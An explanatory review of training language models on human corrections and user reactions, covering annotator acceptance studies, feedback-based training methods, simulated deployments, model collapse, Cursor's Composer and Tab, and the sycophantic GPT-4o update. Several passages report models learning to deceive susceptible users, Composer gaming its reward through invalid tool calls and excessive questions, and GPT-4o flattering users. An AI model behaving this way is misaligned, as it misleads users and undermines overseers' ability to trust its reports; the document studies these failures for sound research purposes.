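Some models can use a correction immediately because they keep examples in a store that people can edit. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tests this on a system that looks for product defects in photographs. The system stores numerical descriptions of small patches from photographs of defect-free products. It divides each new photograph into 784 patches, measures how far each patch is from its nine closest matches in the store, and scores the product by its most unusual patch.

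When a reviewer marks a flagged product as normal, the system adds patches from its photograph to the store, so the next product with the same harmless variation will get a lower score. Retraining would have required machine-learning staff and, in a regulated factory, possibly weeks of approval.

Abbas and colleagues started with ten photographs of good products in each of 15 categories. Corrections significantly improved detection in 12 categories and harmed it in none. The corrections typically closed about two thirds of the gap to a detector built from the full training set, which had 60 to 391 photographs per category. For metal nuts, ten photographs plus corrections worked better than the full set without corrections.

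Editing a detector's store of patches can also make it less accurate. When the detector already had the full training set, adding every patch from each corrected photograph significantly lowered its accuracy in four categories. Adding only patches that differed enough from those already stored prevented this drop in three of the four. Correcting missed defects by removing stored patches that resembled them had almost no effect.

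The researchers found that editing worked as well as giving the detector the same labels when they built it. The advantage of editing is therefore in when and how people supply the labels, because reviewers look only at products the detector got wrong. The tests used only photographs that had never entered the store.

Abbas and colleagues simulated the corrections from the true labels instead of using real reviewers, so every correction was right. A real reviewer who passed a cracked nut as normal could add the crack to the store, and similar cracks would then look normal too. This could do the most damage in a new detector with few stored patches. If the system records where patches came from, someone can delete the bad ones later, whereas undoing the mistake is much harder once a neural network has trained on it.

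### When people accept the model's mistakes

The main objection to training on corrected drafts is that people accept mistakes that look plausible, so the model trains on its own errors. Suppose a mail filter always labels a new kind of invoice fraud as legitimate. If annotators correct 75% of these labels, most of the new training examples of this fraud will be labeled correctly, and the next version can learn to recognize it. If they correct only 20%, retraining will reinforce the mistake.

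Riley and colleagues measured how often translators accept incorrect error marks by planting some. In one document per language pair, they marked random words as major errors in places where three translators had found nothing wrong. On average, translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. One translator left 78.8%. At the average rates, translators would correct most copies of a recurring mistake, but a project that relied on that one translator would keep most of them. A model's own mistakes may also be harder to catch, because they are usually more plausible than marks on random words.

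Zouhar and colleagues tested whether drafts make people overlook errors that the machine hasn't marked. They inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked in the draft. Translators with a draft marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without one, so the drafts didn't seem to stop them reading. But translators with a draft scored the damaged translation lower than the intact version in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without one. They also became more sceptical after seeing such a failure, accepting 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before it and 73% in the one just after. Planting an occasional obvious mistake may help to keep annotators alert, as well as showing who accepts everything.

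A more direct check is to have people label a random sample of examples blind, without seeing the model's answers. Suppose annotators who see the model's labels keep 95% of them, while those who label blind agree with the model only 85% of the time. Because the blind sample is random, the ten-point gap is probably due to seeing the model's labels. With 500 blind examples, the 85% figure is accurate to within about three points. Some of the gap will come from ambiguous examples where either label is defensible, so an expert should read the disagreements before anyone blames the annotators.

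Blind labels cost as much as ordinary annotation, so a team would normally collect them for only a small share of its data. They also can't reveal mistakes that people make even without a model's help. If a codebook doesn't explain how a letter differs from a memo, blind annotators will confuse the two as well, and the team has to rewrite the codebook before it collects more corrections.

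## Experiments on learning from users' reactions

Annotators and robot operators correct a model because they are asked to. Most chatbot users are only trying to get something done, but they react to the model's answers by rephrasing a request, complaining, saying thanks or leaving. Developers can turn these reactions into training data by splitting each conversation into examples with three parts: the prompt (including the conversation so far), the model's answer and the user's next message. If someone asks for a summary of a contract, gets two pages and replies "Shorter, please", the reply is evidence that the summary was too long.

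A conversation with five user messages yields four examples. The model's last answer yields none because the user didn't reply to it, so the data doesn't show whether the user left satisfied or gave up.

Developers can train on these examples in several ways. They can label each answer good or bad based on the user's reaction, then make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. They can have a model rewrite the answer to address a complaint, then train the next version to give the rewritten answer straight away. If a user rephrases a request and gets a better answer, they can treat the two answers as a preference comparison. All of these methods depend on interpreting the reaction correctly.

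### What different reactions can teach

| Reaction | What it can teach | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the user liked the answer | Few people rate, and a friendly tone can win a good rating |
| Rephrased request | That the first answer missed the point | The user may have changed their mind |
| Complaint | That something is wrong, and sometimes what | The user may be mistaken, or may want something new |
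| Edit | Which words the user changed | The change may depend on facts missing from the prompt |
| Reading behaviour | Which parts held the user's attention | Attention can mean interest or confusion |

Ratings are easy to collect and interpret, but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that about 0.1% of a chatbot's messages received a heart, and that training the model too hard to earn hearts produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

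Users' written reactions are far more plentiful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations between people and chatbots and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, pointed out an error and explained it 18 times, and pointed one out without explaining it 13 times. They praised an answer only nine times, perhaps because a complaint may get them a better answer but praise won't.

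Finding this feedback automatically is harder. A language model that searched the same conversations marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 were correct, and it missed over two fifths of the real cases. Still, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it to extract about 174,000 examples from a collection of a million conversations. They fine-tuned three models on some of the answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the originals' 69–82% of the time. But the original models had never been fine-tuned for conversation, so almost any decent set of chats might have helped.

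Training a model on every answer that users praise would reinforce unsafe answers along with useful ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did.

Even a sincere message can be hard to use as a whole, because it may combine several requests. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a fact, says the answer is too long, suggests an analogy from the kitchen and asks for a poem. If the original request set a length limit, every good answer has to get the fact right and stay within the limit, so the model should learn both as defaults. The analogy is optional, and the poem is unrelated to the answer. The paper's method splits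 each message into such parts. It uses required fixes to train the model's default behaviour and optional ones to train a second component that decides when they apply, and it leaves out the rest.

A user's repeated revision requests can show which optional changes that person usually wants. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, November 2026) measures how a model's internal state differs between its first answer and the answer it gives after a revision request. Averaging these differences over a user's conversations cancels much of what was particular to each topic. The system then adds the average to the model's internal state when the same user asks something new, which changes the answer without retraining. In tests with 40 simulated users, the best version for the smaller of two models gained 241 Elo points, equivalent to winning about four comparisons in five. Both the users and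 the judge were language models, so the result still needs testing on people.

Edits are more precise than revision requests. Someone who changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a draft email has marked the exact error. But if the prompt never mentioned the day, training on the edit would teach the model to guess. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that avoids retraining by turning a user's edits into a written description of their preferences and adding it to later prompts.

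#### Mouse movements and eye movements

Recording how users read requires no extra effort from them. Chang and colleagues had 59 Mechanical Turk workers ask chatbots about topics from Wikipedia while a website recorded mouse position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the workers were looking. In 695 of the tasks, workers compared two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

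The researchers trained a classifier to predict these choices from features such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for reward models given only the text and 50% for random guessing. The text didn't predict the choices well because the answers came from good models and rarely contained obvious errors. Mouse data contributed more than eye data, especially for long answers, where people have to move the mouse to scroll. For short answers, workers often read without moving the mouse, and eye movements mattered more.

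Chang and colleagues then trained eight language models on preferences that the classifier had predicted. The models' answers improved nearly three times as much as when preferences were predicted from text alone. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the classifier. The classifier was 64% accurate, so more than a third of its predictions were wrong. That may be acceptable across millions of readers if the errors are random, but not if people linger on confusing answers and the classifier therefore predicts that they prefer them.

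### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

A rating gives one number for a whole answer, but often only part of the answer is bad. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message to judge each word of the answer separately. The method relies on a model's ability, in many cases, to identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's complaint.

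In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Training on this exchange works as follows:

1. The model computes the probability of each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in its answer, given the original prompt and the tokens before it.
2. The system adds the user's reply to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It computes the probabilities of the same tokens again.
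3. For each token, the system compares the two probabilities.
4. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell. During this step the model sees only the original prompt, so it has to learn to behave as if it had already read the complaint.

The comparison in step 3 is a logarithm:

signal = log(probability after seeing the reply / probability before seeing it)

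With made-up numbers, suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 80% at first and 4% with the complaint added to its input. The signal is log(0.04 / 0.80), or −3.0, so training strongly discourages the comma, and the model becomes more likely to stop after "YES". If the probability of "YES" rose from 60% to 66%, its signal is +0.1, and training slightly encourages it. This method doesn't require anyone to rate the answer or write a better one.

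When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative signals. When the user replied to an email draft by asking for 27 times 4, the signals were close to zero, because the question gave no reason to change the draft. The method can therefore ignore many irrelevant messages without a separate step to remove them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which yielded about 50,000 examples. The conversations came from a collection that others had already filtered for signs of feedback. These are the results for two of the models:

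| Test | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Hard mathematics and coding prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The smaller model's score jumped on general requests but fell on hard prompts. The other gains were modest, and the other two models improved by less than two points on every test. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of unfiltered conversations, it still improved slightly at general requests and exact instructions, but its score on hard prompts also fell, from 14.0 to 13.4.

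The conversations contained answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models being trained were learning from other models' mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9, which shows that the gains came from the users' replies and not from copying the answers. A company that trained on conversations with its own current model would have on-policy data, which might work better.

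The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A model that adapts this fast is easy to steer in a bad direction, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a helpful user reply from one that encourages unsafe answers.

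Earlier work shows how this could happen without any user intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained to win the approval of simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on a few ordinary users would probably see nothing wrong.

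### Improvements that model graders miss

Researchers disagree about whether feedback in conversations is good enough to train on. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about. It saw the complaint in one version and answered the original request from scratch in the other. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the new answers. With conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the complaints raised one model's score on 80 short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on a test with longer, harder requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The second model's scores also rose on the short questions and fell on the harder test, where the drop was larger than the first model's. Liu and colleagues concluded that users' feedback is a noisy training signal.

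One reason may be that many complaints add a new requirement. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is a better answer for that person. But a model trained to give that answer to the original request would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. A model that had learned to add unstated requirements would score worse on tests with clear, complete instructions.

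Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring its value is flawed. Most tests of its value, including those of Liu and colleagues, use a model to judge the answers. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether model graders recognise a real improvement.

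First, the researchers took 500 good answers to hard prompts and planted errors in each one in four different ways. For example, they changed a database command that should delete inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. One model revised each damaged answer twice, once after reading a simulated complaint and once without it. The researchers also collected complaints from real conversations and used a model to remove those that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, such as the request for vegan pasta. This removed about half of the complaints, and the researchers took 1,000 from the rest.

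A model grader then judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The researchers picked out the cases where only the revision made with feedback had done so, and asked a grader which revision was better without showing it the complaint:

| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Grader preferred the fixed answer when only one was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
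| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

With real complaints and the larger model, the grader chose the fixed answer only about a third of the time. It rated some of the other cases as ties and chose the unfixed answer in the rest. A team that relied on this grader could easily conclude that feedback makes answers worse.

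Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a grader is worst at recognising fixes it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had the larger model judge the smaller one's revisions. The larger model chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also tended to change tone and layout instead of content, and the grader seemed to reward this. A user who has run the code and seen it fail has information that the revising model and the grader may be unable to work out.

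The models also repaired more errors when complaints were more detailed. On planted errors, a full explanation raised the smaller model's repair rate by 32 points, while saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by 10. For the larger model, the gains were 9 and 3 points.

The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. The model grader counted an answer as fixed if it addressed the complaint, even if the user was mistaken, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. When people checked a sample of the grader's decisions, their agreement with it was high for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but low for real complaints (0.24). A lopsided mix of decisions may have lowered the second kappa, but the 89% figure still depends on decisions that people often didn't confirm.

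The study also trained no models. It shows that a model can use a complaint about an answer to repair that answer, while Liu and colleagues tested whether models trained on such repairs answer new questions better. A biased grader could have hidden some of the benefit in their experiment. But the drop on hard requests may not have been entirely a measurement error, because the vegan-pasta problem could produce the same drop.

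IFEval scores don't depend on a grader, because a program can check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method raised these scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points across the four models, which is a small piece of evidence on the effect of training. Settling the dispute would take a larger experiment comparing models trained with and without users' replies, judged by people who could check the answers.

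### 127 simulated deployments

Most of these studies measure a single round of training. A product that learned from its users would go through many rounds, and mistakes from one could affect the next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated 127 such deployments, some lasting a year. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, shopped for simulated users in an artificial online shop.

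Each day the model attempted 30 purchases, and the users reacted. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on these overnight. The model's score came from 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on, with 100 meaning that every purchase fully matched the request. It started at about 13. The first experiment compared several judges, with four or five runs each:

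| How attempts were chosen for training | Score on day 7 | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| By the true outcome of the purchase | 62 | 63 |
| By the model's own judgment | 55 | 27 |
| By the model's own judgment after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly and then lost most of what they had learned, and longer runs didn't help. In five year-long runs where the model also read the users' reactions, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A single year-long run with true outcomes ended at 61. A team that tested for only the first week would have considered both methods successful.

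#### Polite thanks and invisible failures

Kongsilp next replaced the model's own judgment with a fixed second model that scored attempts using only users' reactions. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and some were polite about failures. One user who wanted loafers and got none wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second model gave this attempt its highest score, so the first model trained on an attempt in which it had bought nothing. Three of the five runs fell to a score of 3 or below after one night of training that included one to three such failures. So few failures could have this effect because the second model accepted only a handful of attempts each night.

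An improved reader first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but the fifth had collapsed after one misread give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, while the runs with true outcomes learned from about twenty. The shortage may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the true-outcome runs to two attempts a day.

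Reading reactions accurately doesn't help if the users don't know what happened. In a second test, the model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that customers couldn't see. One customer asked it to cancel all their flights. It failed, but the customer wrote, "That is all I needed," which the reader correctly took as satisfaction. Of the conversations the reader accepted, 80% were failures.

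A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of tasks at the start and 4% after a month of learning from these reactions. Customers thanking the model for failed tasks can't explain the whole drop, because the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks. With three runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The clearest difference was on airline tasks, where the model ended up completing 35% when it learned from true outcomes and 2% when it learned from customers' reactions.

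Kongsilp suggests waiting for consequences that reveal what the customer couldn't see, such as a returned product or a second call about the same booking. These arrive late, but they aren't skewed by customers being polite.

#### How far the results apply

The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might judge its own work better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the behaviour of those in the shop. The improved reader's instructions also included an example of a user politely giving up that was almost identical to the one the earlier version had failed on, so its success with these users isn't an independent test.

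The shopping task was narrow as well. At first the model completed a purchase in 19% of tasks. Training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The model had mostly learned to press the buy button, and "collapse" meant that it stopped pressing it. More complex skills might decay more slowly, or in ways harder to notice.

Across 97 of the two-week runs, those with more failures among their training examples had much lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly a result of the collapse itself, since a model that has stopped buying can supply only failures. The first night is better evidence, because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failure that night. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

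### Training on a model's own output

The decline of the self-judging models resembles model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the loss of performance when developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. Collapse can appear within a few generations if developers add too little new human data, and recovery is then nearly impossible. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the rarest parts of the original data disappear first.

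Suppose 1% of emails use an unusual but correct format, and a team trains each new model on 100 emails written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 emails use the format. If so, it is missing from the next model's training data and from every later model's. If the format survives one round, it can still disappear in the next, and over enough rounds the chance of losing it approaches 99%. Larger samples slow this loss but don't correct systematic errors.

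The usual reply is that this happens only if generated data replace the human data. *Technohybridism* cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models avoided collapse when developers kept the original data and added generated data to it. In the example, every new model would still be trained on the original emails, which include the unusual format.

Researchers still dispute how much keeping the original data protects against model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes some theoretical work that finds errors stop growing when the original data are kept, and other work that finds this only delays collapse, or that collapse persists even when original and generated data are mixed. If a team keeps adding generated text to a fixed set of human text, the human share shrinks every round, so some researchers recommend adding new human data each time.

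Filtering the generated data is another possible defence. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four programming models on their own output for five rounds, with 5,000 programs per round. Some runs used every program, while others kept only programs that passed an automatic check, such as compiling, or only those the model itself rated highest.

Every model got worse under every filter. On one test, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 37% of the problems at the start. After five rounds it solved 4% without a filter, 10% with the compile check and 12% when it chose its own training data. The compile check removes programs that can't run, but not programs that run and give the wrong answer. The paper calls its automatic checks "human-style", but none of the runs included human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped the decline.

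A filter helps only if it accepts a larger share of the good outputs than of the bad ones. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones, 86% of the accepted programs are correct. If the reviewer accepts 90% of both, the figure is still 40%. By the fifth round, Qwen2.5-Coder's selection had come close to this second case. Of the programs it selected, 32% would run, compared with 33% without selection. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model. That is plausible, but the outside checks they used didn't stop the decline, and for three of the four models, self-selection ended with better results on this test than the outside checks did.

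Kongsilp's shopping experiment gives better support for outside checks. In the run that used true outcomes, the model also trained only on its own attempts, yet it kept its gains for a year. So a model can train on its own output without collapsing, at least on a narrow task, if a reliable check determines which outputs are kept. The models that judged their own attempts had no such check, and 17–47% of the attempts they learned from were failures.

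Original human data and outcome checks solve different problems. Keeping the original emails in the training set would preserve the unusual format, but it wouldn't stop a customer-service model from learning that it had done well when a customer thanked it for cancelling flights that were in fact still booked. To prevent that, the developer has to check the booking to see whether the flights were cancelled.

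## Records from products that train on their users' behaviour

Several companies train models on what their users do, and a few have published the results. These reports cover far more people than any laboratory experiment, and they describe failures that nobody had thought to simulate. But each company chooses what to measure and which results to publish, and outsiders can't check the figures. The failures they report are more convincing than the successes, because a company has little reason to invent mistakes.

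### Code suggestions at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

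Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's competing product, Copilot, used a second, much simpler model for this. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead used the reward to teach the suggestion model itself when to show nothing. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

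If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10% chance gives −0.15. Showing nothing gives 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code and suggest more changes there.

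Nobody has to estimate p during training, because reinforcement learning needs only the model's partly random choices and the rewards they earned. The change to the weights follows the average, over many requests, of:

reward × gradient of log(probability of the choice)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make a choice more likely. The formula is correct only for choices made by the current model, so the data must be on-policy. After every update, Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect their reactions before it can train again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

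The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jackson and colleagues don't give the rates themselves, but suppose programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. For the same work, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 30 (38.4%) and reject 49. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changes whatever the original rate was (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions.

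### Why GitHub stopped relying on acceptance

A programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so acceptance does not always mean the suggestion was useful. Rewarding acceptance also favours suggestions that are easy to get right. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a closing bracket that programmers accept 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.65. A ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time has an average reward of 0.15, although it would save much more typing.

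GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the suggested characters programmers accept and keep. A new model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Counting characters could instead encourage suggestions that are too long. An early version of GitHub's new model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overlong suggestions full of comments (notes for human readers that don't affect how the program runs). GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this, but it added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

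The company now tests a new model in several ways before release. It runs the code the model suggests, has a model grader score it, and asks its own developers and experts in particular programming languages to try the model. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing what they do. Each test can catch problems the others miss. For example, code that runs may still be in a style that no programmer would keep.

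### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Developers usually train such agents on simulated programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who gives the agent its instructions. In 2026 they described a training cycle that uses real sessions and takes about five hours:

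1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a fixed set of tests, which should show whether it has become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

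In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The improvements are small. If users had complained in 100 of every 1,000 sessions, a 3.13% drop would leave about 97 complaints. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints.

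Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. To read a file or run a command, the agent writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no negative reward for them, as it did for failing a difficult task. Training made real attempts at difficult tasks less likely but never discouraged invalid calls, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but the rewards could have produced this pattern without the model intending it. They fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

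A penalty like this has little effect in a long session, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For its next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the tools that exist. Training then moved the model's probabilities, for that step only, towards those it gives when the hint is included. This is similar to the method in the previous section for learning from users' follow-up messages.

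The other way of avoiding bad rewards was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower it, but a clarifying question could not. Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less and less. The developers wanted some questions, because some requests are ambiguous, but under this reward asking another never became a disadvantage. The team noticed the decline because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it changed the reward.

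Tab receives a reward of 0 when it shows nothing, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But when someone asks an agent to fix a bug, an unnecessary question wastes their time, so the agent's reward has to penalise inaction.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulated task gives it a higher score. The argument works well for failures that users notice, but it doesn't cover a program that runs correctly at first and stores customers' passwords unprotected. The programmer may keep that code without complaining, which raises the reward.

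### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on approval involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to its default model, GPT-4o, since May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small changes separately and then combined them.

OpenAI's April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used several other rewards, and the balance between the rewards shapes how the model behaves.

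*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's offline tests, which don't involve users, generally looked good, and that the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds that the company had compared several candidates. Users preferred the answers of one that employees called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

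Experts at OpenAI also test each new model by hand, and some felt that HH's behaviour was slightly off. Accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI says that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of a sound answer), and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

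The release began on 24 April and was complete the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

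The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and the late March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's account describes the restored version only as more balanced.

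#### What caused it

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account, which it calls an early assessment, it says that several changes had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

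Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside OpenAI, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a model trained with every change except the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it used some of the same feedback as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would also do well in the test.

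After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is hard to measure, because HH had also done well on daily returns. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the result is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

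#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B test results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

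OpenAI still had commercial reasons to seek users' approval. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

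### Hearts and helpfulness at Meta

Meta published a cleaner test of what happens when a company rewards approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot in the same way, except for the weight on a reward model that predicted whether users would give an answer a heart. They then gave each version to a random group of users, with at least a million prompts per group:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
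|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

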